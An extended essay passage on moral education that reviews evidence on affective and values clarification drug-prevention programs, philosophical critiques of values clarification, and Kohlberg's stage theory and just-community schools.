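Public health agencies openly wanted fewer children to use drugs. In the 1960s schools had mostly tried information and scare tactics. In the 1970s many turned to "affective" programs, which worked on pupils' feelings, self-esteem and decisions and often included values clarification. The idea was that pupils who understood their own goals would see that drugs got in the way. Evaluations of these programs therefore test exercises like those in the handbooks, but the people who ran the programs were not neutral about the outcome.

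Janvier, Guthmann and Catalano (1980), in *An Assessment of Evaluations of Drug Abuse Prevention Programs*, found 52 evaluations. Of these, 28 had designs too weak to support any conclusion, and only half of the 52 measured drug use. Only nine had both an adequate design and a measure of drug use. Three of these nine concerned programs that relied on work with values alone, and Janvier and colleagues judged two of the three effective.

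One of the two was a values clarification program in the high schools of wealthy Marin County, California. Students who had six, nine or fifteen hours of it reduced their drug use compared with 29 similar students, but the fifteen-hour group had only five members. The other was a week of small-group discussions about alcohol at a Catholic boys' school near Boston. In the following year, slightly more of the participants than of the comparison boys got drunk, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The participants who got drunk did so less often than the comparison boys. Janvier and colleagues counted this as a success because the program aimed at moderation, but an evaluator who wanted the boys not to drink would have judged the same results differently.

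In the third program, pupils in Coronado practiced making decisions and weighing the satisfactions of drugs against their risks. Its evaluator concluded that the program reduced drug use, but Janvier and colleagues thought his data didn't justify that conclusion. Fourth-grade boys in the values classes smoked and drank much more often than the other fourth-grade boys, though they used glue, pills and marijuana slightly less. About 40 percent of the pupils who took the first questionnaire didn't take the last one. Janvier and colleagues still thought that values programs deserved further experiments.

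The largest of these experiments took place in Napa, California, from 1978 to 1983. According to the National Institute on Drug Abuse's *The Napa Drug Abuse Prevention Project*, the researchers wanted to learn what promising programs could achieve under favorable conditions. They tested seven programs, six of which never mentioned drugs. In the one closest to values clarification, called Magic Circle, teachers led small discussions meant to help third- and fourth-graders understand themselves and others. Teachers in programs like this one attended weekly two-hour workshops for nine to twelve weeks, and a trainer then visited their classrooms. This was probably more help than most teachers who bought the values clarification handbook received.

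Eric Schaps and the other evaluators found no pattern of benefits from any of the six programs. They didn't change how pupils saw themselves, their classmates or school, and had no effect on attendance, grades or drug use. The seventh program, a course on drugs and how to resist pressure to take them, helped seventh-grade girls in one of two studies, but the benefit was gone a year later. Schaps and colleagues attributed some of the failures to teachers who rarely used what they had learned, but that can't explain all of them, because programs that ran as planned failed too.

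The most worrying result came from Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1988), *Affective and social influences approaches to the prevention of multiple substance abuse*, which compared two programs for seventh-graders in another set of schools. One taught pupils to resist social pressure, and the other used affective education. The researchers tested pupils before the programs and again twelve and twenty-four months later. Pupils taught to resist pressure were slower to start using tobacco, alcohol and marijuana. The affective program had no preventive effect, and by the final test, classrooms that received it had significantly more drug use than classrooms that received neither program.

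An affective program combines several techniques, and any of them might be responsible for Hansen and colleagues' results. The results therefore don't show that pupils heard that drugs were a matter of personal choice and chose accordingly. The problem can also arise without any talk about values. Janvier and colleagues describe a careful experiment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 935 junior high pupils either had ten weekly lessons on the facts about drugs or didn't. Those who had the lessons knew more about drugs and also used them more.

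Other researchers pooled the results of many programs, expressing each as an effect size, which is the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. The National Academies' *Evaluating Prevention Program Effects* reports that Nancy Tobler's 1989 analysis of 91 programs found that affective programs had an effect on drug use of 0.07 or less. An effect of 0.07 would move the average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Adding information about drugs didn't help. Programs built around interaction between peers did better, at 0.42, but some of the strongest results came from very poor studies. In one, the comparison group was four teenagers who had dropped out of the program, some of them after a confrontation over turning up intoxicated.

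Robert Bangert-Drowns was stricter about which evaluations he accepted. He pooled results from 33 school programs, most of which gave information, either alone or with affective exercises. The programs had a large effect on what students knew about drugs, a smaller effect on their attitudes, and an effect on their behavior that was indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence against affective drug education is stronger than the evidence against values clarification in general. Leming's reviews left open whether the exercises helped pupils with anything. Researchers studying drug use specified the outcome, trained the teachers, followed the pupils and pooled the results, and still found little or no benefit. That comes reasonably close to showing that these programs didn't prevent drug use. The evidence that they made drug use worse is much weaker, because it comes mainly from one trial.

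### Choices that depend on the chooser's preferences

Health researchers have found a better use for clarification exercises in patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments. A woman with early breast cancer can often choose between having the whole breast removed and having only the lump removed, followed by radiation. Her chances of survival are about the same either way. A decision aid explains the options and may include questions about how much she values keeping the breast or avoiding weeks of radiation. These questions resemble the ones Raths used about alternatives and consequences.

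Researchers can evaluate such an aid without deciding which operation is better. They ask the patient what matters to her and check whether she chose the treatment that fits. In *Clarifying Values* (2021), Holly Witteman and colleagues pooled randomized trials of these exercises. Patients who did them were a few percentage points less likely to choose a treatment that conflicted with their own stated values, and they felt somewhat less torn about the decision. Part of this small benefit may come from people wanting to be consistent with what they have just written down, but the trials are still better evidence than anyone produced for the exercises in schools.

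Perhaps values clarification works when the chooser's own preferences are the right standard for the choice. A woman who would hate to lose her breast has a good reason to choose the smaller operation. A seventh-grader who smokes because he values fitting in may understand his own values just as well, but the health agency was paying to discourage smoking.

Counseling seems to fit this explanation too. Kirschenbaum points out in *Re-introducing values clarification to the helping professions* that motivational interviewing, often used with people who drink too much, relies on clarifying questions to build on the client's own motivation to change. Many of these clients already half want to change, which is not true of a classroom of twelve-year-olds. However, Kirschenbaum helped write the values clarification handbook, and the success of these therapies doesn't show how much the clarifying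 questions contribute.

Other differences might also explain why the exercises seem to help patients more than they helped pupils. Patients are mostly adults facing one important decision, and the decision aid gives them the relevant facts. Pupils moved between topics such as dog food, seat belts and fallout shelters, often without having to decide anything.

School evaluators also rarely checked whether pupils' choices matched what they cared about. Olson came close when he asked ninth-graders whether they acted on their values, and he got a positive result. The method might well have helped Ruth choose between softball and a science club, but nobody tested this. A researcher could do so now by giving the same pupils the exercise on two questions, such as which elective to take and whether to copy a friend's homework. She could ask the pupils whether they had chosen the elective well, but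 she would have to decide that copying was wrong before she could say whether the exercise had helped with the homework.

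## The argument that values clarification contradicted itself

While doctoral students tested values clarification in classrooms, philosophers of education argued that it could not be what its founders claimed. Some complained that it gave pupils no reason to prefer honesty to cheating, and others that it pressed a particular ideal of life on them while claiming to press none. Critics often made both complaints in the same article, although a method that taught no values could hardly indoctrinate anyone. Less often, they objected that nobody could choose values in the way the founders required.

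### Hair length and honesty

The 1972 handbook begins with a list of questions that trouble the young, and the mixture shocked Ryan. The list includes questions about growing one's hair, living with Bill before marriage, the dangers of marijuana and how to improve race relations. The marijuana question is partly medical, and anyone who asks how to improve race relations already assumes that they ought to improve. The founders recommended the same process for all of these questions, and Kazepides complained that they treated capital punishment and the existence of God like mouthwash and yogurt.

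Anne Colby objected in a 1975 review that the founders of values clarification did not separate moral values from other values and would not let pupils ask one another why they had chosen as they did. Alan Lockwood also distinguished moral values from other values. *Some problems with values clarification* (Craig, 1981) quotes his remark that supporting a policy of ending human lives is a different kind of decision from preferring one entertainment to another.

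The critics' argument about relativism goes roughly like this:

1. A teacher using the method judges a value only by how the pupil came to hold it and whether she lives by it.
2. A value with any content can pass those tests.
3. So the method gives a pupil no ground for preferring one value that passes to another.
4. The founders offered the method as a replacement for telling pupils what is right.
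5. So a school that relies on it gives pupils no ground for preferring honesty to dishonesty.

A method that stops at step 3 may be respectable. Spelling teachers give pupils no grounds for preferring true sentences to false ones, but that doesn't mean they deny that truth exists. They don't, however, offer spelling as a replacement for history. Because the founders offered values clarification as a replacement for moral teaching, the argument depends on step 4.

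Even then it only shows a gap in what the school teaches. Many critics went further and called the founders relativists. That claim needs separate evidence, and some exists. The 1966 book calls values "personal things" by definition. Wagner (1981), in *Simon, Indoctrination and Ethical Relativism*, quotes the handbook's advice on discussing who is to blame in a problem situation: "There really is no right answer."

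The founders of values clarification, however, denied in 1978 that every belief is as good as another. They wrote that they were confident of some of their convictions but left open "a tiny hole of possibility that we may be wrong." Ryan objects that this would stop schools from being certain of any value. Still, the admission is odd for a relativist, because a person can be wrong about honesty only if some view of honesty is right. The founders' real difficulty was that they kept their convictions out of the method, so a pupil could satisfy all seven criteria without learning what Raths believed about honesty.

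Ryan's argument is stronger when he asks why pupils should weigh consequences at all. Weighing them makes sense only if some consequences are better than others, and the founders never said whether a pupil should look for what is better for herself, for other people or for society. They could reply that she should judge consequences by her own purposes. That works when Ruth compares grades with softball, but when a pupil is thinking of copying a friend's test, copying may serve her purposes.

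### A pupil who values cruelty

Critics often tested the method on Hitler, as Suttle and Craig did, and Wagner quotes another philosopher who added Genghis Khan. A schoolboy is a better test because a teacher might encounter such a case.

Suppose that Neil, who is fourteen, humiliates a smaller boy called Paul every week. Nobody pressured him into it. He has considered leaving Paul alone and has thought about the consequences, including a likely suspension and Paul's misery, which he enjoys. He is proud of what he does and tells anyone who asks. Neil meets all seven criteria. Ryan made the same point about criminals, who he thought would receive the highest marks. Neil also shows none of the symptoms that Raths associated with a lack of values, such as apathy or flightiness. Kazepides observes that villains can be purposeful and enthusiastic too, and that the rest of us don't want them to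 be.

The founders would have stopped Neil, because they wrote in their 1966 book that when a child chooses a value "unacceptable to the majority," adults must deny him the right to act on it. This rule protects Paul, but it lets the majority decide which values pupils may act on. In a segregated town, it would also have stopped a white girl from eating lunch with Black children, because the majority found that unacceptable. The rule also has the strange result that if Neil's teachers prevent him from acting, his cruelty fails the theory's last two criteria and is no longer one of his values, though he likes the idea as much as ever.

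A more hopeful reply is that people who reflect seldom turn out like Neil. J. J. Brummer, who defended the method in 1984, attributes to its founders the belief that people will choose wisely in most conflicts if someone encourages them to reflect. Rogers had expected much the same. The evaluations of the 1970s did little to support this prediction about human nature. Ryan also asks what "wisely" could mean. If it means "after reflection and with a clear head," then Neil has chosen wisely. If it means anything more, the founders were relying on a standard they had not given the pupils.

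### Teaching an ideal without saying so

Other critics thought the founders did have such a standard and were teaching it on the quiet. Richard Baer gave a 1977 article the title "Values Clarification as Indoctrination." Suttle called the founders' position "relative absolutism," meaning that they treated all value judgments as relative except the ones their method needed. The argument about covert teaching has four steps:

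1. Teachers using the method treat free choice, reflection, tolerance and public affirmation as part of living well.
2. Thoughtful people disagree about whether everyone should live like this.
3. Teachers train pupils to live like this through repeated exercises, without presenting it as a view they might reject.
4. So teachers pass on a contested ideal while telling pupils that their values are entirely up to them.

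The founders supplied the evidence for the first step. Kazepides quotes their 1966 statement that, from their own set of values, it is "'bad' not to use the valuing processes," and that people who don't use them probably live less rich lives. He also objects to the word "process" because it makes valuing sound like digestion, which naturally works the same way in everyone, when in his view the founders were recommending a way of valuing. Smitch notes that the list of criteria grew from five to seven and, by 1973, to seventeen, which suggests that the founders were choosing what to recommend.

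Smitch also found the ideal in the founders' vocabulary. They used seemingly descriptive words, such as "purposeful" and "flighty", to praise and blame. In a 1962 article, James Raths discussed pupils in the fifth to eighth grades whose test scores showed good work but whose teachers found them frivolous. He diagnosed a lack of purposefulness, treating indifference to schoolwork as a defect even in pupils who did it well.

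The sample lesson on honesty, in which Ginger asks whether the class can decide to cheat, illustrates the third step. A pupil named Sam says you have to be "all one way or all the other." The teacher tells him to wait, because "as usual" the class is first looking for alternatives. Sam may well be wrong, since another pupil has just admitted to lying about a friend's ugly dress. But he has suggested that honesty may not be something we choose from a set of alternatives, and the teacher treats this as a failure to follow the procedure. Kazepides thought the teacher should have asked when some higher principle might justify a lie.

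Wagner turned the argument into a dilemma. If values clarification contains no moral doctrine, he says, it is not moral education. It resembles a lesson in choosing a soft drink, where the teacher can only have children taste several, recall the sensations and name a favorite. Even the Marquis de Sade thought he had to argue for his view that moral principles are products of the imagination, and Wagner wanted pupils to learn what such an argument requires. If the method does contain a doctrine, teachers are indoctrinating pupils, because they never ask them to examine it.

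Wagner calls the doctrine ethical egoism, meaning that an action is right solely because the person prefers it. Philosophers usually use that name for the view that people should pursue their own interests, and a pupil who prefers to give her money away is not an egoist in that sense. Wagner also offers no evidence that pupils came to believe the doctrine. Still, his dilemma is a problem for the founders. They could avoid the first half by saying that they never meant to provide moral education, but Simon and Polly deSherbinin had described the method in 1975 as "basically moral."

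A pupil the founders would have liked is a harder case for them. Suppose Leah keeps the Sabbath because God commanded it. She prizes it, tells classmates about it and observes it every week. But she did not choose it from among alternatives, and she thinks it would bind her whatever she chose. By the seven criteria, the Sabbath is not one of Leah's values. Even a friendly question from her teacher about what other possibilities she has considered presupposes that Leah is mistaken about what a commandment is.

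The founders accepted that some pupils would not want to take part. A critical article from the Catholic Education Resource Center quotes their remark that children may "choose not to develop values" and that the teacher should support this choice too. In 1978 they added that they did not want to imply that a person was defective because her life remained confused. Neither remark applies to Leah, who is not confused and believes she already has values. The founders could say instead that she has freely chosen to obey. Many religious people would describe their faith that way, but Leah doesn't, and a neutral teacher should not correct her.

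### Speaking in front of the class

In 1975, John Stewart raised the more practical problem that making pupils affirm their values in front of each other invites peer pressure. A seventh-grader voting on values by show of hands can see how her classmates vote. She may then learn which values are safe to admit to, even though the method was supposed to free her from that pressure.

The values continuum could make this worse. Smitch quotes Simon's advice to put positions at the ends "so far out that no one would dare support them," which makes the middle look sensible. On one continuum about military service, a person at one end would lie about his age to enlist, and a person at the other would go to jail rather than cooperate with the draft. Some young Americans did go to jail over the draft, and a pupil from a pacifist family would find her brother's position at the far end of the blackboard.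 Smitch points out that the teacher could have moved the ends by adding a willingness to kill, or to leave for Canada.

Craig also thought many exercises invaded pupils' privacy by leading them to reveal things about their families or their sexual preferences that could cause trouble at home. The founders answered that pupils had the right to pass, and they later asked pupils to affirm values only "when appropriate." These are real safeguards, but a pupil who passes on a question about her parents' marriage still reveals something to the class. A teacher could protect privacy better with private notebooks or a secret ballot. She would have to give up public affirmation as a criterion for having a value, but Kirschenbaum had never liked that criterion.

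A teacher who keeps her own opinion out of the discussion also leaves more room for the opinions of the loudest pupils. The British philosopher Mary Warnock objected to neutral teachers for a different reason in 1975, when Stenhouse's project had made them a subject of debate in Britain. She thought that pupils learn to draw conclusions from evidence partly by watching somebody do it, so a teacher who assembles the evidence but doesn't say what she concludes from it leaves out the part they most need to see. Warnock also thought that pupils should meet an adult who has moral principles and is willing to defend them.

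Simon would have called this modeling, and he doubted that it worked, since children had too many models to choose from, including parents, teachers and movie stars. Craig replied that most of us can remember a teacher whose example made us better, which is true but doesn't show how often this happens. The teacher in the honesty lesson states a view of honesty but supports it only by saying that tests wouldn't work without the rule. Pupils learn what the teacher prefers but never see anyone reason about honesty, so Warnock's objection stands.

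### Where the first values come from

Frederick Ellrod's regress argument against values clarification concerns the method's demand that people choose their values freely. A regress is a series of steps in which each step depends on an earlier one of the same kind.

1. Something is your value only if you chose it freely after weighing the alternatives.
2. To weigh alternatives, you must already care about something that makes one of them better.
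3. If you chose to care about that, you needed something earlier to guide that choice, and so on back.
4. A child has made only so many choices, so the series has to begin with something she cares about but did not choose.
5. So every value she chooses rests on something that the founders would not count as one of her values.

Ruth, for example, decides that top grades aren't worth giving up softball for. Softball matters to her because she loves being outdoors with her friends, but she never chose to love that. She may have picked it up from an older sister. If her decision about grades is free only when she also freely chose every value behind it, then neither she nor anyone else has ever made a free decision.

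The founders had part of an answer. Suttle quotes their statement that pupils should apply the process to "already formed" beliefs as well as to new ones. They assumed that a child already has some values when she starts. Ruth could judge her love of softball by her other concerns next week, and examine those concerns later. She can revise any of them, though not all at once. On this account, a value is hers because she still holds it after examining it, wherever it came from. Kirschenbaum's change from criteria to processes fits this reply well, because it lets people hold values more or less thoughtfully instead of requiring each value to pass a test.

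But the reply weakens the founders' case against moralizing. They had argued that a value someone else imposes won't guide a child when nobody is watching. But if what matters is whether a value survives scrutiny, then a father who teaches his daughter to be honest has given her a value she can later examine and keep. He may even have given her the standard she will use to examine everything else. The problem began with the requirement of free choice, which the founders added in 1966. Raths's five tests of 1963 required people to deliberate, wherever their standards came from, and he could have accepted Ruth's love of softball as a starting point.

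### What the founders gained by admitting to values

In 1977 Kirschenbaum, Harmin, Simon and Leland Howe published a defense of the method and denied that it was value-free. Raths, Harmin and Simon repeated the denial in their 1978 edition. Ryan reports that Brummer cites Kirschenbaum for the values the method needs: freedom, justice, equality and rationality.

This admission answers the charge of contradiction, because people who openly favor freedom and rational thought can ask pupils to think freely without being hypocrites. It also lets Neil's teacher tell him that tormenting Paul is unjust whether or not he has reflected on it. And it makes the teaching less covert, at least for teachers who read the preface. Pupils didn't read it, but a teacher could have told them about the admission. She could have written "You should choose your own values" at one end of a continuum and "Some values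 bind you whether you choose them or not" at the other, and let Leah argue with the rest of the class.

But once the founders admitted to promoting justice, they could no longer object to other people's moral teaching just because it promoted something. They had to argue that their own values or teaching methods were better. Brummer conceded that a theory of values education may not be able to "have it both ways," because it looks more like moralizing as it moves away from relativism.

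The founders also had to explain what their four values meant and what to do when those values conflict. Ryan cites Mortimer Adler's point that too much freedom works against equality. A father who pays for a tutor uses his freedom to give his daughter an advantage over her classmates, and a teacher who values both freedom and equality has to decide what to say about it. Ryan found no account of justice in the founders' work that would help the teacher decide. In 1984, Dwight Boyd and Deanne Bogdan dismissed the changes in the second edition as rhetoric covering the relativism of the first.

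The founders sometimes tried to avoid these problems by making a more modest claim. In 1978 they wrote that they did not mean to imply that everyone should be more thoughtful about values, and that they only offered help to those who were ready for it. Ryan says this reduces the method to an invitation. An adult can decline an invitation to a weekend workshop, but Smitch wondered whether children who are legally required to attend school have the same kind of choice.

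Prakash (1988) offers a more ambitious defense in *'Desires' Clarified, Much of 'Value': A Plea for Values Clarification*. Prakash answers Boyd and Bogdan by placing the method in a long tradition of thought about ethics and education, and its critics in a competing one. On this view, the founders' ideas of morality and education were out of fashion rather than arbitrary or mistaken.

This is partly right. Several critics assumed that morality consists mainly of principles about how to treat other people, and concluded that asking pupils about softball wasn't moral education. Yet philosophers since ancient Greece have also asked what makes a life go well, and by that standard a person who spends years chasing something she doesn't want has made a serious mistake. Raths's question "Whose life are you leading?" is part of that inquiry. But that tradition could be wrong, and it doesn't obviously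 support neutrality. Aristotle wanted people to examine their lives, but he also thought they could love the wrong things, and he would have been willing to tell Neil that he did.

### Which objections apply to any neutral teacher

The argument about relativism refutes values clarification only as a complete moral education. It does not apply to a teacher who uses the exercises to help pupils choose a hobby and separately teaches them why they shouldn't cheat, or to Stenhouse's chairman, who was neutral only about controversial issues. Stewart's objection is narrower still, since a secret ballot would resolve most of it.

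The argument about covert teaching applies much more widely. Any teacher has to decide which questions to ask and what counts as a good discussion, and she cannot do either without valuing something. Changing the exercises would not help, because no teaching method can be free of values. But a teacher can decline to favor one side on abortion while insisting that pupils listen to each other. Political philosophers distinguish several kinds of neutrality partly for this reason. The teacher's insistence on listening is a value too, though Leah could accept it far more easily than the claim that she must choose her own commandments.

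The regress argument shows that no pupil can make all her own values, however adults behave. Whether her father preaches or her teacher keeps silent, the child already cares about things she didn't choose. The teacher therefore can't assume that holding back leaves the choice to the child alone, because the child will choose with whatever her family, friends and television have already given her. It doesn't follow that the teacher should add more.

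Warnock's objection is different because it identifies a drawback of neutrality and doesn't depend on showing that neutrality is impossible. A teacher may decide to accept that drawback when her class is discussing an election and her pupils' parents disagree. Accepting it would be much harder to justify when Neil asks what is wrong with tormenting Paul.

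## Kohlberg's attempt to teach reasoning instead of conclusions

Lawrence Kohlberg thought a teacher could help Neil see what is wrong with tormenting Paul without telling him the answer. He argued that she should improve how her pupils reason about right and wrong, and let them reach their own conclusions. His cognitive-developmental approach became the main rival to values clarification. He arrived at it by rejecting two easier options.

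Kohlberg objected to character education as American schools had practiced it in the 1920s and 1930s. He called it a "bag of virtues" and complained that everyone had his own bag. Researchers of the 1920s included honesty, service and self-control, while Aristotle included pride. Even people who agree on the words disagree about how to apply them. Supporters of the student protests of Kohlberg's time saw courage and idealism where opponents saw irresponsibility. So a teacher who sets out to teach responsibility may end up teaching her own opinion of what is responsible.

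The other option was relativism, which Kohlberg illustrated with a high school senior named Bob. Kohlberg had asked him about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist sells the only drug that might save her for ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Bob said he would steal it too, but he wouldn't call this right or wrong for everyone, because it depended on how Heinz was "oriented morally." Kohlberg thought a teacher could do better than agree with Bob, without telling him whether Heinz should steal.

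### The six stages

Kohlberg adopted the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that children's thinking differs in kind from adults'. He gave moral dilemmas to 75 American boys over a period of years and sorted their answers into stages by the reasons they gave. A boy's score did not depend on whether he thought Heinz should steal the drug. The table lists the stages, with an invented pupil's reasons for not copying a friend's test.

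| Stage | What makes an action right | Why the pupil won't copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment. | "I'd get detention." |
| 2 | It serves my needs, sometimes through a fair trade. | "I'd owe her a favor." |
| 3 | People close to me approve of it. | "My parents would be so disappointed." |
| 4 | It is my duty and upholds the social order. | "A school can't run if we all pick which rules to follow." |
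| 5 | It respects rights and rules that people have agreed to. | "We all accepted the test on the same terms." |
| 6 | It follows principles of justice that I would want everyone to adopt. | "I'd be treating everyone else's work as worth less than mine." |

She could also defend copying at some of these stages. At stage 3, for instance, she might say that a good friend would let her.

Kohlberg claimed that everyone moves through the stages in this order without skipping any, though many people stop partway. He put most American adults at stages 3 and 4.

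Kohlberg asked two boys, Tommy and Richard, whether a doctor should kill a dying woman who wants to escape her pain. Both had doubts about the killing, but for different reasons. Tommy, at thirteen, thought she might be better off, but her husband wouldn't want it: "you can get a new wife, but it's not really the same." Kohlberg scored this as stage 2 because Tommy valued the woman partly for her usefulness to her husband. Richard, at sixteen, said that God had put life into everyone and that killing her would destroy something sacred. Kohlberg scored this as stage 4 because Richard saw life as part of a religious order that applied to everybody.

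Kohlberg found the same sequence in Mexico, Taiwan and Turkey. When he asked Taiwanese village boys whether a man should steal food for his starving wife, many said yes, because otherwise he would have to pay for her funeral. Boys in an Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, said he needed her to cook. Both answers are stage 2. In the three cultures where Kohlberg compared social classes, middle-class children moved through the stages faster and farther than working-class children, so he may have been partly measuring schooling.

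### Why Kohlberg did not consider this indoctrination

Huitt explains that a story had to contain a real conflict and divide the class. The teacher got pupils at neighboring stages to argue about it. When stage 2 pupils argued with stage 3 pupils, she supported and clarified the stage 3 arguments. Later she had the stage 3 pupils argue with pupils at stage 4. Neil might say that tormenting Paul is fun and that Paul can't hit back. His teacher would hope that a classmate asked how he would feel if someone did it to his little brother, and she would make sure he heard the question.

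Kohlberg's first defense of this approach relied on a distinction between the content and the structure of a moral judgment, which Nelson (1989) describes in *A Study of Teacher Student Interaction in Two Models of Moral Education*. Content is the choice a person makes, such as stealing the drug in the Heinz case, and structure is the form of the reasoning behind it. Kohlberg claimed to teach only structure, so a pupil could finish the course either supporting or opposing the theft.

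Kohlberg also thought that pupils themselves determined the direction in which their reasoning developed. In his experiments, children could usually follow arguments up to one stage above their own, and they preferred the highest stage they could follow. A stage 3 child tended to give way to a stage 4 child, who understood the stage 3 arguments but rejected them. Kohlberg reasoned that children would not be so selective if they were just responding to fine words or an adult's prestige.

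When Kohlberg's son was six, he told his father that fear of the police keeps people from stealing. Kohlberg answered that most people think stealing is wrong and wouldn't want others to take their things, but his son replied, "I just don't see it."

Teaching reasoning instead of conclusions answers the charge of indoctrination well, because Kohlberg's pupils heard reasons and could reject them. But the teacher sided with the higher-stage reasoning in every argument, so she was not neutral.

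### The disagreement with Simon

Sidney Simon and Kohlberg disagreed in print about what should replace moralizing. Simon titled a 1971 article "Values-Clarification vs. Indoctrination," as if teachers had to choose between them. Kohlberg based his summary of values clarification on a passage by a writer named Engel, which Simon had quoted in that article. Engel admitted that teachers had to inculcate one principle, that "in the consideration of values there is no single correct answer." Kohlberg replied that this was itself a fixed belief, and a false one, so anyone who taught it was indoctrinating pupils in relativism.

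Kohlberg called values clarification a valuable part of social studies but objected to stopping there. In one published unit he described, pupils discuss a dilemma and find that one cares about avoiding punishment and another about other people's welfare. The teacher uses this to show that people's values differ. Kohlberg wanted her to then ask which was the better reason.

Simon could have answered that Kohlberg was still moralizing, by calling Neil's reasons immature rather than his values wrong. Even so, Simon and Kirschenbaum included work by Kohlberg in their 1973 collection of readings on values clarification.

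The two methods may have sounded fairly similar in class. Nelson took sample exchanges between teachers and pupils from the literature on both methods and had coders rate the teachers' replies for empathy, respect and genuineness, qualities Carl Rogers thought helped people grow. The ratings were low for both methods, and Nelson concluded that there was no significant overall difference between them.

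### What dilemma discussions changed

*In Search of Effective Character Education* reports gains in about 80 percent of semester-length studies, averaging a quarter to half a stage. The gains appeared when the discussions unsettled pupils' existing views and exposed them to reasoning from the next stage up. Most gains were under a third of a stage, and they occurred in stages 2, 3 and 4.

Kohlberg's early figures fit this pattern. Over four months, 35 percent of pupils in his discussion classes moved up one stage, compared with 5 percent in control groups. If no other pupils changed stage, the average rose by three-tenths of a stage more in the discussion classes than in the control groups.

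In 1985 Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma pooled 55 studies in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* The participants ranged from junior high school students to adults, and the programs lasted from a few hours to a year. All the studies used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire on which people judge how important various considerations are to a dilemma. Schlaefli and colleagues called the overall effect of dilemma discussion "modest."

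These results are more favorable than those for values clarification, but the test also resembled the lessons more closely. A pupil who gives a stage 4 argument in an interview after a semester of hearing them may think differently than before, or she may have learned how people talk in such discussions.

None of the dilemma studies in Leming's review measured how pupils behaved. Kohlberg did have evidence that people at the highest stages behave better. In a study of a hundred sixth-graders, 20 percent of those at stages 5 and 6 cheated on experimental tests, compared with 75 percent of the rest. Among college students the figures were 11 and 42 percent. But the classroom discussions mostly moved pupils between the lower stages, so these differences are weak evidence about whether the discussions would reduce cheating.

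Moving up one stage might even make some pupils behave worse. Leming cites a study of fourth- and eighth-graders in which those at stage 2 had more conduct problems than those at stage 1 or stage 3. A child who obeys to avoid punishment may become harder to manage when she starts asking what's in it for her. Kohlberg saw a similar pattern when Berkeley students occupied a university building over political freedom. About 80 percent of stage 6 students and about 60 percent of stage 2 students joined the sit-in, compared with only 10 percent of those at stages 3 and 4.

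Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, take a more favorable view of the evidence. They cite a 1980 review by Augusto Blasi as showing a positive and significant link between moral reasoning and action, while Leming cites the same review as showing that the link is weak. Both can be right, because a weak link is statistically significant if researchers study enough people.

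Whatever their stage, people's actions may also depend on whether they reason autonomously, which roughly means having a clear idea of the right thing to do without relying on authority for it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Kohlberg had moral interviews from 26 of the participants and later divided them by whether they reasoned autonomously. Of the autonomous reasoners, 86 percent quit the experiment, whatever their stage, while none of those who clearly deferred to authority did. The difference is striking, but 26 people is a very small sample.

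### Whether the highest stage is the best

Kohlberg argued that each stage was better than the one before because it kept the earlier distinctions and added new ones, much as a scientific theory improves on its predecessor. Bottery (1990), in *The Morality of the School*, objects that calling a stage "more adequate" means calling it better, which is already an ethical judgment. The order in which people reach the stages can't show that later ones are better, just as cynicism wouldn't be correct merely because people reliably became more cynical with age.

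Kohlberg scored Richard's later answers about the dying woman as stages 5 and 6. At twenty, Richard thought she had rights as a human being and that her own choice mattered. At twenty-four, he said that human life "takes precedence over any other moral or legal value," whether or not anybody values it. Kohlberg counted it as progress that Richard no longer based the value of life on God's authority.

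Leah keeps the Sabbath because God commanded it, so she would presumably stay at stage 4 until she found a different reason. Yet a theologian could understand every distinction Richard had learned to make and still think Richard was closer to the truth at sixteen.

Kohlberg also drew political conclusions from stage 6. He thought a person at that stage would probably not approve of a sit-in against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the war in Vietnam, because the protesters were breaking just rules and depriving other people of their rights. Many thoughtful people would have weighed those rights differently.

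Carol Gilligan made a different objection in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. She argued that Kohlberg had built his stages around justice and rights and neglected care and responsibility, which she thought better reflected women's moral perspectives. Kohlberg's scorers might place the girl whose friend stole a sweater at stage 3 if she thinks mainly about what her friend needs from her, and at stage 4 if she thinks about upholding the law. Gilligan would not accept that the stage 4 answer is more mature.

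Snarey and Samuelson conclude that Gilligan was partly right, because care is a separate moral concern that Kohlberg's interviews and scoring manual did not adequately represent. But later research found no significant bias against women in Kohlberg's standard scoring system, and both sexes reason about justice and about care.

Communitarian critics complained that Kohlberg emphasized individuals and their rights at the expense of the community. Research outside the West gave them some support. The first four stages appeared in virtually every culture studied, but people who reasoned from principles used some principles that were missing from Kohlberg's scoring manual.

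In a 1983 reply to critics, Kohlberg and two colleagues now described his stages as stages of reasoning about justice, which left room for other parts of morality, and they no longer claimed to have established the sixth stage empirically. Kohlberg also retreated from his claim that the facts of development show how people ought to reason. Bottery found the revised theory "safer but far less interesting." It was also less useful to teachers, who now needed some other reason to support stage 4 arguments over stage 3 ones.

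A teacher who won't say whether Heinz should steal still needs a standard of good reasoning. She might ask only that pupils get their facts right and answer objections, which is close to what Stenhouse wanted from his chairmen. Neil could probably do both and still torment Paul. If she also requires pupils to count everyone's interests equally, Neil's reasoning fails, but then she is teaching a substantial moral view. Kohlberg did require this, so his teachers could answer Neil, but Leah had grounds to object. A developer that rewards a model for good moral reasoning, whatever the conclusion, would also have to decide how much its standard of good reasoning should require.

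### Rules that pupils helped to make

Kohlberg had already changed his mind about teaching content. In his 1978 article "Moral Education Reappraised," he wrote that teachers have to deal with behavior as well as reasoning. Snarey and Samuelson quote his new view that an educator "must be a socializer, teaching value content and behavior." He had once rejected this kind of teaching as indoctrination, but he now accepted it as long as teachers recognized pupils' rights and let them help make and uphold the rules.

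By "indoctrination" Kohlberg now meant little more than advocacy, since pupils could argue back and vote against the teacher.

Kohlberg's educational work had led him to reread the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that people learn morality as members of a group. Kohlberg concluded that moral education should change the culture of a school as well as the reasoning of each pupil. He and his colleagues set up "just community" schools inside two existing high schools, one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one in the Bronx. Staff and pupils met to decide democratically how to run each community. They could discuss what to do about money missing from somebody's locker instead of whether Heinz should steal.

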